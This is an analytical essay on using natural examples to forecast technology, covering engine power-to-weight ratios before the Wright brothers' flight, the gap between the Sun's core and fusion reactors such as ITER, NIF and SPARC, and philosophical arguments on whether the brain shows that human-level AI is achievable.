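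Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, uses much the same idea for forecasting. Kokotajlo imagines an argument in the late 1800s between Shorty, who expects flying machines soon, and Longs, who doesn't. Shorty says the key variables are the engine's power and weight. Once engines have as much power for their weight as bird muscle, Shorty expects that people should be able to work out the details of a flying machine within a few years.

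Longs replies that nobody knows what the key variables are or can explain how birds soar without flapping and steer without crashing. Evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, Longs adds, so people might have to build and crash many generations of machines before one works.

Kokotajlo had guessed the answer before looking at any data. Halfway through the first draft, he looked up the Wright engine's power-to-weight ratio and found it was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. The graph showed that engines improved over time and that the first flight came at about the point when their power-to-weight ratio matched the bird's. Kokotajlo concluded that the decade in which the airplane was invented depended on engines, while insight and experiment determined who invented it.

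Kokotajlo admits that the data are rough. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many early engines, and most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, of which the engine may be only half. The figure for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo says that doubling or halving it would barely change the picture, which may be true on a graph covering two centuries, but the difference matters more when trying to pick a year. Physiologists' estimates for flight muscle run from around 100 watts per kilogram in steady flight to several hundred in a burst at take-off, so "parity with birds" covers a wide range.

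There is a good physical reason to expect a threshold of this kind. In his 1901 lecture, Wilbur Wright compared an airplane with a boat. A boat that makes 40 miles an hour on 1,000 horsepower will still make 4 miles an hour on one horsepower, because the power it needs rises with the cube of its speed. Boatbuilders could therefore start with weak engines and improve gradually. A flying machine that does 50 miles an hour on 1,000 horsepower may need 500 just to stay in the air, so with 400 it would not fly at all. When a technology is useless below some level of a quantity such as power, that quantity is worth tracking.

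Kokotajlo also argues that more power makes the rest of the design easier. He says people would eventually have flown without the Wrights, because even a very crude design would work with engines 100 times as powerful for their weight. His example is a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady.

Readers pointed out that a low centre of gravity doesn't steady such a craft, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had made an embarrassing mistake. He had meant the example to show that enough power makes insight less necessary, but it failed because he was wrong about balance. The Wrights describe a similar mistake by early experimenters, who hung the weight far below the wings. Their machines swung like a pendulum until they lost all stability. Modern drones fly on several rotors and a great deal of power, but they also rely on sensors and a computer that corrects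 their balance many times a second.

### Langley's engine and the Wrights'

If engine power was what held flight back, Langley should have flown first, because he had the best engine. His assistant Charles Manly had rebuilt it from an unreliable motor by the New York engineer Stephen Balzer. McCutcheon (2022) reports in *Selected Early Engines* that the rebuilt engine produced 52.4 horsepower and weighed 207.5 pounds. Google Arts & Culture describes its power-to-weight ratio as the best in the world until 1906.

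The Wright engine was crude by comparison. Orville Wright calculated from tests with a later engine that it had delivered about 12 horsepower in the first flights. Hobbs reports that figure in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* and lists the engine's weight as 140 to 180 pounds. The higher weight includes water and oil, according to *Wright Engines & Props*, and is the fairer one to compare with Langley's 207.5 pounds. The table adds the small steam engine that Scientific American had described, almost certainly the one John Stringfellow exhibited in London in 1868.

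| Engine | Horsepower | Weight (lb) | Pounds per horsepower | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stringfellow's steam engine with boiler, 1868 | about 1 | 13 | 13 | 126 |
| Wilbur Wright's estimate of what would do, 1901 | 6 | 100 | 17 | 99 |
| Wright engine with water and oil, 1903 | 12 | 180 | 15 | 110 |
| Langley's engine, 1903 | 52.4 | 207.5 | 4 | 415 |

Langley's engine had almost four times as much power per pound as the Wrights'. Stripped of accessories, it weighed 120 pounds and had about five times as much power per pound as a 140-pound Wright engine. The two aircraft weighed roughly the same, so Langley's also had over four times as much power for each pound it had to lift.

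Samuel Langley's full-size airplane fell into the Potomac twice in 1903. On 7 October it dropped off the end of its launching track, and on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew, it broke up on launch with its pilot, Charles Manly, on board. Monash University repeats the explanation that the craft snagged on its launching gear the first time. Smithsonian magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly* blames the failures on Langley's belief that he could simply enlarge the small models he had flown in 1896, one of which covered 4,200 feet.

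The magazine attributes the trouble to drag, but wing strength was probably more important. Making a model four times as large in every direction multiplies its weight by 64 but the cross-section of each spar by only 16. Every square inch of spar then carries four times the load, which Langley's best engine could not reduce.

Langley's failure shows that a powerful engine was not enough. It is weaker evidence that the missing element was control, because the machine broke before Manly, who had never flown a glider, could steer it. In 1914 Glenn Curtiss, who was fighting the Wrights over patents, repaired and altered the machine and put it on floats. With the original engine, which by then produced about 35 horsepower, it made hops of no more than five seconds. The floats added a lot of weight, so this was not a clean test either.

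Maxim's machine is better evidence on control. In 1894 his 8,000-pound steam-driven machine ran along a track and lifted itself with about 360 horsepower, or one horsepower for every 22 pounds. The Wright Flyer, nine years later, had one for every 62 pounds, so Maxim had nearly three times as much power for the weight. Wilbur Wright said Maxim's machine was wrecked because its operators could neither balance nor steer it.

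By 1901, Wilbur regarded the engine problem as largely solved. He knew of several builders who had made motors weighing 9 pounds per horsepower, about half the weight he thought he could accept. No manufacturer offered a suitable engine when the brothers needed one, so they started designing their own shortly before Christmas 1902. According to Hobbs, they had it running in about two months. Langley's engine had taken five years. The Wrights had asked for only 8 horsepower and got 12, and they used the extra power to carry 150 pounds of stronger structure. In a January 1904 letter, which the Shapell Manuscript Foundation reproduces, they wrote that the Flyer still had more power than it needed for level flight.

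### What a forecaster could have learned from engines

Kokotajlo can still be right about the decade. The Wrights could build an engine in two months only because the car industry had spent years learning to make light petrol motors. They could not have built one in 1880, however well they understood balance.

Events in Europe also support him. In November 1906 the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris in a boxy machine with a 50-horsepower engine about as light for its power as Langley's. In January 1908 Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit in a biplane that could not warp its wings, so he had to skid round the turns using the rudder. Both had far more power than the Wrights but far less control. Europeans had heard about the Wright gliders from Chanute in 1903, so their work was not entirely independent, but they did not copy the Wrights' control system. Without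 the Wrights, somebody else would probably have made a short powered flight within about three years. Good control might have taken longer. When Wilbur demonstrated banked turns in France in August 1908, the local pilots were astonished.

Longs was right that balance was hard, but badly overestimated how much searching it would take to achieve. The Wrights measured about 50 wing shapes and made about a thousand glides in their busiest season, far fewer trials than billions of generations.

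Shorty would have found it harder to decide which engine to count. Stringfellow's steam engine had already beaten the Wrights' ratio in 1868, if its published figures are right, and a forecaster who took it at face value would have expected airplanes in the early 1870s. The editor's 1853 remark about fuel explains most of the discrepancy. A small steam engine that lets its steam escape uses about 35 pounds of water per horsepower every hour. At 12 horsepower, an hour's flight would take about 420 pounds of water as well as the fuel. Orville Wright's figure for the 1903 engine implies about 7 pounds of petrol for the same flight.

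If an hour's supplies are counted along with the engine, Stringfellow's engine no longer qualifies, and the date when the threshold was met moves much closer to 1900. Maxim's engine still qualifies because it had condensers to recover its water. A forecaster who saw Maxim's machine lift off its rails in 1894 could reasonably have expected practical flight within a year or two, which would have been about a decade too early.

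## Checking whether nature's conditions can be reproduced: the Sun and fusion reactors

The Wright brothers did not have to reproduce a bird's surroundings, because an airplane flies through the same air as a buzzard. Hydrogen at the centre of the Sun, however, fuses under the weight of nearly 700,000 kilometres of gas, which fusion engineers cannot reproduce on Earth. Before using the Sun's example to adjust a forecast about fusion reactors, a forecaster should list the conditions under which fusion happens there and ask which of them people can create.

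### The Sun's core and two fusion machines

The table below compares the centre of the Sun, ITER and one laser shot fired at the National Ignition Facility in August 2021. ITER is a very large international tokamak under construction in southern France. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma (a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose from its atoms). The confinement time for the Sun and ITER is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat escapes. For the laser shot, it is how long the fuel burned before it flew apart.

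| | Centre of the Sun | ITER, as planned | Laser shot, August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Ordinary hydrogen | Deuterium and tritium | Deuterium and tritium |
| Temperature | 15 million °C | 150 million °C, rising to about 230 million at the centre | About 126 million °C |
| Density (kg/m³) | 150,000 | 0.0000004 | About 65,000 |
| What confines the plasma | Gravity | Magnetic fields | The fuel's own inertia |
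| Confinement time | About 4.6 million years | 3.7 seconds | 0.09 billionths of a second |
| Fusion power per cubic metre | 276 watts | About 360,000 watts | Roughly 10²⁸ watts, for that instant |

The densities and times for the two machines come from Wurzel and Hsu, whose figures for ITER are projections. The Sun's confinement time is a rough estimate. A cubic metre at its centre holds about 4 × 10¹⁶ joules of heat and would take 4.6 million years to release it at 276 watts. The table's figure for ITER's power per cubic metre is the planned 500 megawatts of fusion power divided by the 1,400 cubic metres inside its vacuum vessel, a volume given in World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The plasma will fill only part of the vessel, so the power in each cubic metre of plasma should be higher than this.

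Neither machine comes close to reproducing the Sun's conditions. ITER's plasma will be about 3 million times less dense than air. The laser squeezed its fuel to within a factor of three of the Sun's density, but the fuel blew apart almost at once. Scientific American's *See How Fusion Energy Could Power the Future* describes magnetic and inertial confinement as the two earthly substitutes for gravity. Both use a hotter plasma than the Sun's and a different fuel.

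### Why the Sun's reaction is so slow

Protons, the nuclei of ordinary hydrogen, repel each other because they are positively charged. At 15 million degrees, a typical proton has only a few thousandths of the energy needed to overcome that repulsion. A small fraction of colliding protons get through anyway, by quantum tunnelling.

Even then, the protons almost always fly apart again, because two protons can't form a stable nucleus. They stay together only if one of them turns into a neutron during the moment they are close. This change depends on the weak nuclear force and is extremely rare. It produces a nucleus of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, which has one proton and one neutron.

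The next step in the Sun shows that the weak force is a greater obstacle than electrical repulsion. A new deuterium nucleus lasts only a few seconds before another proton fuses with it. The repulsion is the same as before, because deuterium also has a single positive charge, but no proton has to change into a neutron. By contrast, the average proton spends several billion years in the core before it fuses, according to Bromova, in *Why do we want to try to ignite a completely different type*. Nearly all of that wait is due to the weak force. This makes the proton-proton reaction by far the slowest in the chain, so it sets the Sun's lifetime, as *Electro-Weak Transitions in A=2,3 Nuclei in Pionless Effective Field Theory* (2022) explains. The reaction is too rare for any laboratory to measure its rate, so physicists have to calculate it from the theory of the weak force, as *Solar fusion cross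 sections II* (2010) does.

Reactor designers avoid the problem by starting with nuclei that already contain neutrons. Deuterium has one and tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen, has two. When they fuse, their protons and neutrons rearrange into a helium nucleus and a spare neutron. At the temperature of the Sun's core, a deuterium-tritium pair would react about 10²³ times as readily as a pair of protons. Heating the mixture from 15 million to 150 million degrees makes the reaction nearly 10,000 times faster again.

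Even with a fuel that much better, a reactor can't run at the Sun's temperature, because a hot plasma gives off X-rays. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, calculate that below about 50 million degrees a deuterium-tritium plasma loses more heat as X-rays than its own fusion can put back, however well the machine confines it. In the Sun, the surrounding gas absorbs and re-emits X-rays over and over, so their energy takes a very long time to reach the surface. A reactor's plasma is so thin that X-rays pass straight out, which is partly why reactors have to run at ten times the Sun's temperature.

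The change of fuel also creates problems that don't arise in the Sun. Tritium has a half-life of 12 years and hardly exists in nature. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion heat would burn about 56 kilograms of it a year, and the world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms, so the plant would have to make its own. It would do this by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons from the fusion reaction strike it. The neutrons carry 80 per cent of the reaction's energy, and they also damage the machine's walls. The Sun's main reactions release no free neutrons, so solar physics doesn't help engineers protect the walls or produce tritium.

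### A gigawatt from the Sun's core

Suppose engineers could somehow install a piece of the Sun's core in a power station. A large station needs a few gigawatts of heat. To get one gigawatt at the Sun's best rate of 276 watts per cubic metre, they would need

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 276 watts per cubic metre ≈ 3.6 million cubic metres

At 150 tonnes per cubic metre, this would weigh

3.6 million × 150 ≈ 540 million tonnes

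A cube of gas from the Sun's centre, where fusion releases 276 watts per cubic metre, would have to be about 154 metres on each side to produce a gigawatt. The average across the core is closer to 30 watts per cubic metre, so a typical piece of the core would need about nine times the volume. It would weigh only three or four times as much, because the gas is thinner away from the centre. A resting person gives off about 100 watts from 0.07 cubic metres of body, or 1,400 watts per cubic metre, five times as much as the centre of the Sun. A plasma like ITER's would need about a gram of fuel in the chamber at any one time to produce a gigawatt.

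The Sun is nevertheless very hot inside because it is so big. Fusion produces heat throughout its volume, but the heat can leave only through the surface, and a bigger body has less surface per cubic metre. For the same reason, a compost heap stays warm in the middle while a handful of compost goes cold.

Gravity holds all this together. The pressure at the Sun's centre is about 260 billion times that of the Earth's atmosphere, far more than any container could withstand. A ball of gas needs about 8 per cent of the Sun's mass, or more than 25,000 times the mass of the Earth, to keep ordinary hydrogen fusing under its own weight. Gravity also regulates the rate of fusion. If the core produces too much heat, it expands and cools, and fusion slows.

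The Sun proves that fusing light nuclei releases energy, and that fusion can run steadily for billions of years inside an object of stellar mass. But people can't reproduce the Sun's gravity or size, so a reactor has to hold its plasma some other way. The Sun doesn't show that any other way can hold a plasma long enough.

### What a reactor needs instead

John Lawson, an engineer at the British atomic laboratory at Harwell, worked out the requirement in a secret 1955 report, published two years later. Physicists now usually express it as the triple product, which is the plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and its energy confinement time.

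The required value follows from a simple balance. Each deuterium-tritium reaction gives 14.1 million electronvolts of energy to a neutron, which escapes, and 3.5 million to a helium nucleus, which has an electric charge and can stay in the plasma and heat it. The plasma "ignites" when this heating alone makes up for the losses. Let n be the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T the temperature, τ the energy confinement time, E the energy of the helium nucleus, and R the reactivity, which measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature. Leaving out the X-rays,

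heating per cubic metre = n² × R × E ÷ 4

loss per cubic metre = 3 × n × T ÷ τ

Setting these equal and multiplying through by T gives

n × T × τ = 12 × T² ÷ (R × E)

The right-hand side depends only on the fuel and its temperature. Physicists measure plasma temperatures in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. For deuterium and tritium the right-hand side is smallest at about 14 keV, or 160 million degrees. Below that, the reactivity falls off steeply, and well above it the reactivity no longer rises fast enough to keep up with T². At 14 keV, R is about 2.4 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second and E is 3,500 keV, so

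n × T × τ = 12 × 14² ÷ (2.4 × 10⁻²² × 3,500) ≈ 2.8 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

Wurzel and Hsu include the X-rays and get 2.9 × 10²¹. A machine needs about a sixth of that, 4.6 × 10²⁰, for the fusion power to equal the heating power that the fuel absorbs. These figures are for a pure, uniform plasma, and a real one needs higher values. Other fuels are much harder to ignite. Deuterium with helium-3, which some companies favour because it produces fewer neutrons, needs 18 times the triple product for ignition, at nearly five times the temperature.

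On the same scale, the centre of the Sun reaches nearly 10⁴⁶, some 3 × 10²⁴ times the 2.9 × 10²¹ that a deuterium-tritium reactor needs. The Sun needs such a high value because the proton-proton reaction is so slow. It reaches that value through a density and a confinement time that no reactor will have, so its example doesn't show whether people can reach 2.9 × 10²¹ without a star's gravity.

The triple product is a good candidate for fusion's limiting quantity, as power for weight was for flight, but it can be misleading. A longer confinement time can make up for low density, but neither long confinement nor high density can make up for a low temperature. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, passed 10²¹ at only 2.6 keV, which is too cold for much fusion. Very hot plasmas can also have a misleadingly high triple product. The American tokamak TFTR set the tokamak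 record of 7.9 × 10²⁰ in 1995 at 43 keV, yet its fusion power was only 16 per cent of the heating power going in. The European tokamak JET reached about 63 per cent in 1997 with a lower triple product.

A power station needs much more than break-even. ITER, a tokamak, is planned to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10. If a plant with those figures turned the 550 megawatts of heat into electricity at 40 per cent efficiency, it would generate 220 megawatts. If its heaters were 50 per cent efficient, they would use 100 of those, leaving 120 for the magnets, pumps, refrigerators and customers. At a gain of 4, the heaters would use all the electricity. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power stations will need a gain of at least about 20 with magnets and about 100 with lasers.

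### From Eddington to the hydrogen bomb

When Eddington proposed in 1920 that stars run on fusion, other physicists objected that the stars were not hot enough for hydrogen nuclei to overcome their repulsion. They were right by the physics of the time. Eddington told the critics to go and find a hotter place, because he was sure the energy had to come from somewhere.

Theorists discovered tunnelling in 1928, and a year later Robert Atkinson and Fritz Houtermans used it to show how nuclei could fuse in stars. The stars were shining, so any theory that ruled out their source of energy was probably wrong, and Eddington saw this years before anyone knew what the mistake was. This evidence was probably the natural example's most useful contribution to fusion.

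In 1934 Mark Oliphant, Paul Harteck and Rutherford fired deuterium nuclei at targets containing deuterium and saw them fuse. This was direct evidence that people could cause fusion, so the Sun was no longer needed to show it. But the apparatus used far more energy than it released, because most of the nuclei in a beam lose their energy to electrons in the target before they can fuse. The year before, Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and his doubt was reasonable for beams and solid targets. To get useful power, engineers would have to heat all the fuel and stop the heat from leaking out.

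*Weak capture of protons by protons* credits Hans Bethe and Charles Critchfield with the first theory of the proton-proton reaction. In 1939 Bethe published a full account of how stars burn hydrogen. It included a second route, catalysed by carbon, which he wrongly thought was the Sun's main source of energy. Once physicists knew the Sun's reactions, they could see that a power station would need different ones, which made the Sun less attractive to engineers as a model.

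Lyman Spitzer, a Princeton astrophysicist who studied the thin gas between the stars, began thinking about a reactor in 1951, after Argentina falsely announced that it had achieved controlled fusion. He named his design the stellarator, after the Latin for star, but it has little else in common with one. A stellarator uses magnetic coils to hold a thin plasma in a twisted tube, and Spitzer meant it to burn heavy hydrogen. He knew from astronomy how plasmas and magnetic fields behave, which was useful, but he could not tell from this how fast a particular plasma in a particular tube would lose its heat.

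On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded the first full-scale hydrogen bomb on a Pacific atoll, with a yield equivalent to about 10 million tonnes of TNT. An ordinary atomic bomb compressed and heated a tank of liquid deuterium until it fused. Most of the energy came from uranium split by neutrons from the fusion, but the fusion itself probably released the equivalent of over two million tonnes of TNT.

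The hydrogen bomb tested in 1952 was much closer to a fusion reactor than any star was. People had built it, it ran on heavy hydrogen, and it released far more fusion energy than had gone into setting it off. It weighed about 75 tonnes, so nobody could still argue that net fusion energy required the gravity of a star. The bomb was better evidence than the Sun against every doubt about fusion that the Sun's example addressed, so after 1952 that example should have had almost no effect on forecasts of fusion power.

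The hydrogen bomb still didn't give engineers what a power station needs most, a way to produce fusion gently and without an atomic bomb to start it. In the 1970s, engineers at Los Alamos studied a way around this problem, which was to explode small hydrogen bombs regularly in a huge underground cavern and use the heat to drive turbines. The scheme might well have worked, but nobody built it.

### Whether planners relied too much on the stars

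People expected fusion power much too soon. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who chaired a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably produced fusion from heat alone, but had to withdraw the claim within months. Wurzel and Hsu now put the temperature of ZETA's plasma at about a million degrees and its confinement time at a ten-thousandth of a second.

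The example of the stars may have encouraged this, because a reactor can sound like a copy of something that has worked for billions of years. Publicity for fusion still uses the comparison. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Recipe for a Small Star* presents the laboratory's National Ignition Facility as a way to make a "miniature star", and forecasts that the star will give out 10 to 100 times the energy needed to ignite it. The best shot that Wurzel and Hsu list gave about 4 times the laser energy. Physicists have found it harder to keep the heat in than to reach the temperature, but the comparison makes temperature seem like the main difficulty because "hotter than the Sun" is easy to grasp.

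The other reading is that the planners knew the example of the stars did not show how to achieve controlled fusion on Earth, which was the hard part. Bhabha cited the hydrogen bomb in his argument. He and his colleagues had also just seen nuclear fission go from discovery in 1938 to a working reactor in 1942 and grid electricity in 1954, which must have made a 20-year forecast for fusion seem reasonable. By 1955 Lawson had written down the required conditions and remarked on how severe they were. No serious designer tried to copy the Sun's fuel, density or means of confinement.

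On this reading, the planners misjudged how well a magnetic field would confine plasma, which they could not have learned from the stars. Spitzer's group hoped that plasma would leak across the field slowly, through ordinary collisions, but turbulence carried the heat out far faster. By 1969 Princeton's large Model C stellarator had a triple product of only about 10¹⁴. In the same year the Soviet T-3 tokamak reached 2 × 10¹⁶, 200 times as much, and Princeton soon converted Model C into a tokamak.

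Physicists are still working on turbulence. In 1982 they found that a tokamak plasma, if heated strongly enough, can switch suddenly into a state that holds its heat much better. Designers have since had to estimate the heating required by extrapolating from earlier machines. Lee (2026), in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*, reports that researchers at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne now have a model that reliably predicts it.

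The second reading fits the engineers better. Even if nobody in 1955 had yet known what powers the stars, physicists would still have had the 1934 experiments and the bomb, and I don't think Bhabha's forecast would have been different. The first reading is more plausible for the public and politicians, who heard about stars more often than about confinement times.

Planners also knew that the date depended on money. In 1976 the US energy research agency published a plan with several levels of spending. It expected a demonstration power station by about 1990 at the highest level and by about 2005 at a modest one. At the lowest level, it thought the country might never get one. Spending soon fell to about the lowest level or below. The missed dates are hard to interpret because some of the delay came from difficult physics and some from too little government funding.

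Despite this, the best tokamak triple product rose about 40,000-fold between T-3 in 1969 and TFTR in 1995. No tokamak in Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 tables has beaten TFTR's figure since, largely because ITER, the next big step, was late. Someone extending the trend in 1995 would have expected ignition within a few years.

### The ignition shot of December 2022

Laser fusion passed break-even before magnetic fusion. At the National Ignition Facility, 192 laser beams enter a gold cylinder about the size of a small coin and heat its inner walls until they give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a capsule two millimetres across, which drives the deuterium and tritium inside towards the centre. Fusion starts in a small hot spot there and spreads into the denser fuel around it before the capsule flies apart.

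In the break-even shot of 5 December 2022, the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the capsule released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. Physicists had been trying to pass break-even for about 70 years, and this shot showed that it was possible.

The facility's history shows that a close existence proof does not guarantee quick success. In the 1980s American weapons scientists used X-rays from underground nuclear explosions to implode small fuel capsules. Most of the details are still secret, but the scientists said the tests had resolved basic doubts about whether such capsules could work. The tests were about as close to the facility's goal as an existence proof could get. Yet the facility missed its target of igniting a capsule by 2012, and a shot in September 2013 returned less than 1 per cent of the laser energy.

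Progress after that came mostly from better implosions. Between September 2013 and April 2025, the laser energy rose by about a sixth, from 1.8 to 2.1 megajoules, while the fusion energy rose about 600-fold, from 14 kilojoules to 8.6 megajoules. A forecast based only on laser energy would have missed this increase. The biggest jump came during 2021, when the gain rose from 0.09 in February to 0.69 in August. By then the fuel was hot enough for its own fusion to heat it further, so small improvements in the capsule and the laser pulse greatly increased the fusion energy.

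Even so, the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, and a generator would have turned the heat from the 8.6-megajoule shot into only about 4 megajoules of electricity. A plant would have to fire about 116 shots of that size every second to supply a gigawatt of heat, but the facility's full-power shots are hours apart. *Thermal Fusion of Light Nuclei*, a University of Texas course page, is far more pessimistic and calls fusion power proposals "a total bust". It is right that break-even ignores the cost and inefficiency of the equipment. But it also reports a general view that the laser facility has no chance of reaching its design goals. That has been much too sweeping since 2022, when the facility met one of its main goals by producing more fusion energy than laser energy.

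### Where fusion stands in late 2026

No magnetic machine had passed break-even by August 2026. JET's 1997 result came closest among tokamaks. In October 2023, shortly before it closed, JET released 69 megajoules in a single experiment, much more than any laser shot, but its heating power was nearly three times the fusion power it produced. Tokamaks and stellarators can also hold hot plasma for longer than they once could. Scientific American reported in 2025 that one machine of each type had kept plasma at the right temperature and density for nearly a minute.

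On 25 and 26 November 2026, ITER's builders lowered the seventh of the tokamak's nine sections into place, a load of about 1,400 tonnes with less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) puts the project about six months ahead of the schedule it adopted in 2024 and its cost at €22 billion. The last two sections should be in place by the middle of 2027. But the 2024 schedule was a long postponement, and Wurzel and Hsu date ITER's full-performance results to 2039. If ITER works as planned, its triple product will be 7.4 × 10²¹, about nine times the tokamak record.

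SPARC, the Commonwealth Fusion Systems machine, should reach nearly the same triple product as ITER in a much smaller chamber. Wurzel and Hsu project a confinement time of only 0.77 seconds, a fifth of ITER's, but four times the density. The company can aim for this because its magnets are stronger. SPARC's main field will reach 12.2 tesla, against about 5.3 for ITER, and the pressure that a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of its strength. By August the company had tested 13 of the large magnets and found them nearly identical, according to Shankland. The company says it designed SPARC for a gain above 10, so the machine could fall well short of that and still break even. It could also break even either by running the magnets at full strength with ordinary confinement or by using a weaker field with the better confinement that physicists discovered in 1982.

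Investors seem to find this persuasive. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) describes the company's August funding round as the largest for any fusion firm since its own $1.8 billion round in 2021. Although no fusion firm has yet passed break-even, Banks (2026) reports in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* that about 70 per cent of them still expect private fusion to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s.

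Other private machines are much further behind, though headlines can obscure this. In October General Fusion, a Canadian company that compresses plasma mechanically, announced that it had passed 1 keV, about 12 million degrees, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). This is real progress from an earlier test, in which the company squeezed a plasma for 139 millionths of a second but heat leaked out so fast that the nuclei warmed by only 5 per cent. Still, 12 million degrees is cooler than the centre of the Sun and less than a quarter of the minimum temperature at which deuterium-tritium fusion can sustain itself in a reactor.

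In August the Californian company Fuse announced the highest neutron yield of any commercial fusion firm, 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot (Proctor, 2026, *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*). Even if every neutron came from deuterium-tritium fusion, the shot released less than 4 joules of fusion energy, about enough to lift an apple to an upstairs window. The December 2022 laser shot released nearly a million times as much.

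SPARC is the most important machine to follow over the next year or two. In August the company expected to start operating it within months, first with low-power plasmas and then with stronger ones. Wurzel and Hsu give 2027 as the date for its projected performance. If SPARC falls well short of that performance even though its magnets work properly, the most likely reason will be that the plasma loses heat faster than predicted, as happened in Spitzer's stellarators.

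## Judging whether the brain proves that machines can match human intelligence

The hydrogen bomb showed in 1952 that people could get net energy from fusion, so the argument no longer had to rely on the Sun. For most of its history, AGI research had no such man-made example. Only the human brain had general intelligence, so the case that a machine could have it rested almost entirely on the brain.

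The philosopher Chalmers (2010) put this case in numbered steps in *The Singularity* and called it the emulation argument. He uses "emulate" to mean simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior, and "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
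3. If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that would stop people from using a capacity they had, such as a disaster or a deliberate ban. He thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

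Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body seems to be one, and it is hard to deny that the brain is too without holding that something non-physical affects how neurons behave. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for such non-physical influence.

Philosophers have disagreed more about the third premise. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a program could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. A forecaster can do the same, because a system that did all of a chemist's work would transform chemistry whether or not it understood the subject.

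The argument depends mainly on its second premise, which Chalmers supports in two ways. First, he says that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and so can emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. If that is right, emulating a brain is possible in principle. Second, he says that biologists keep learning more about biological machines and show no sign of reaching a limit. This is meant to show that emulation is achievable, but it is an extrapolation from the record of science, which the existence of brains does not support.

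### Physics that a computer might not reproduce

The physicist Roger Penrose denied that any computer could do what a brain does. His argument, in the 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, starts from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. For any consistent set of formal rules that covers arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules can't prove. Penrose held that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, which would mean that mathematical understanding can't consist of following rules. Since he thought the brain was physical, he concluded that it must use some physical process that no computer can reproduce. He looked for this process in quantum events inside microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes in neurons.

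Most logicians reject the first step. A mathematician can be sure that Gödel's statement is true only if they are sure that the rules are consistent, and nobody can be sure that the rules their own brain follows are consistent. The physics is also disputed. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that a suitable quantum state in a microtubule would last only about 10⁻¹³ seconds, ten orders of magnitude less than a neuron takes to fire. Penrose's collaborators recalculated the time as up to about a ten-thousandth of a second, and argued that gel and ordered water around the microtubule could extend it to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second, long enough to affect a neuron.

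Chalmers replies that if the brain can exploit an exotic quantum process, engineers could in principle build a device that exploits it too, although it wouldn't be an ordinary computer. So even if Penrose is right, the brain still proves that a physical system can be intelligent. His objection matters much more for forecasts of AGI based on trends in computer chips, because if he is right, those trends would describe progress on the wrong kind of machine.

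Chalmers answers the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in the same way. Dreyfus argued that people don't think by applying rules to symbols, as the AI programs of the 1970s did. That may well be true, but it leaves open other kinds of mechanism, such as networks of simple connected units. The leading AI systems of 2026 are such networks.

### Systems too complex to model

More recently, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) accepts that the brain is entirely physical but disputes the second premise. It argues that a computer runs an algorithm, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model, so if nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing power will reproduce what the system does. Landgrebe and Smith think this is true of all organisms, which keep changing, exchange energy with their surroundings and behave differently in different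 contexts.

Their technical term for the trouble is non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a process that is not ergodic from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth goes up by half or down by 40 per cent each round, with equal chances. Averaged over all gamblers, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round:

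(1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05

But a gambler who wins half the time has their wealth multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. After 100 rounds, the average wealth across all gamblers is about 130 times the starting stake because a few have won enormous amounts, while the typical gambler has 0.5% of their stake left.

Machine learning is weak here because engineers adjust a system until it does well on past examples, and the mathematics guarantees good results on new cases only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets this condition.

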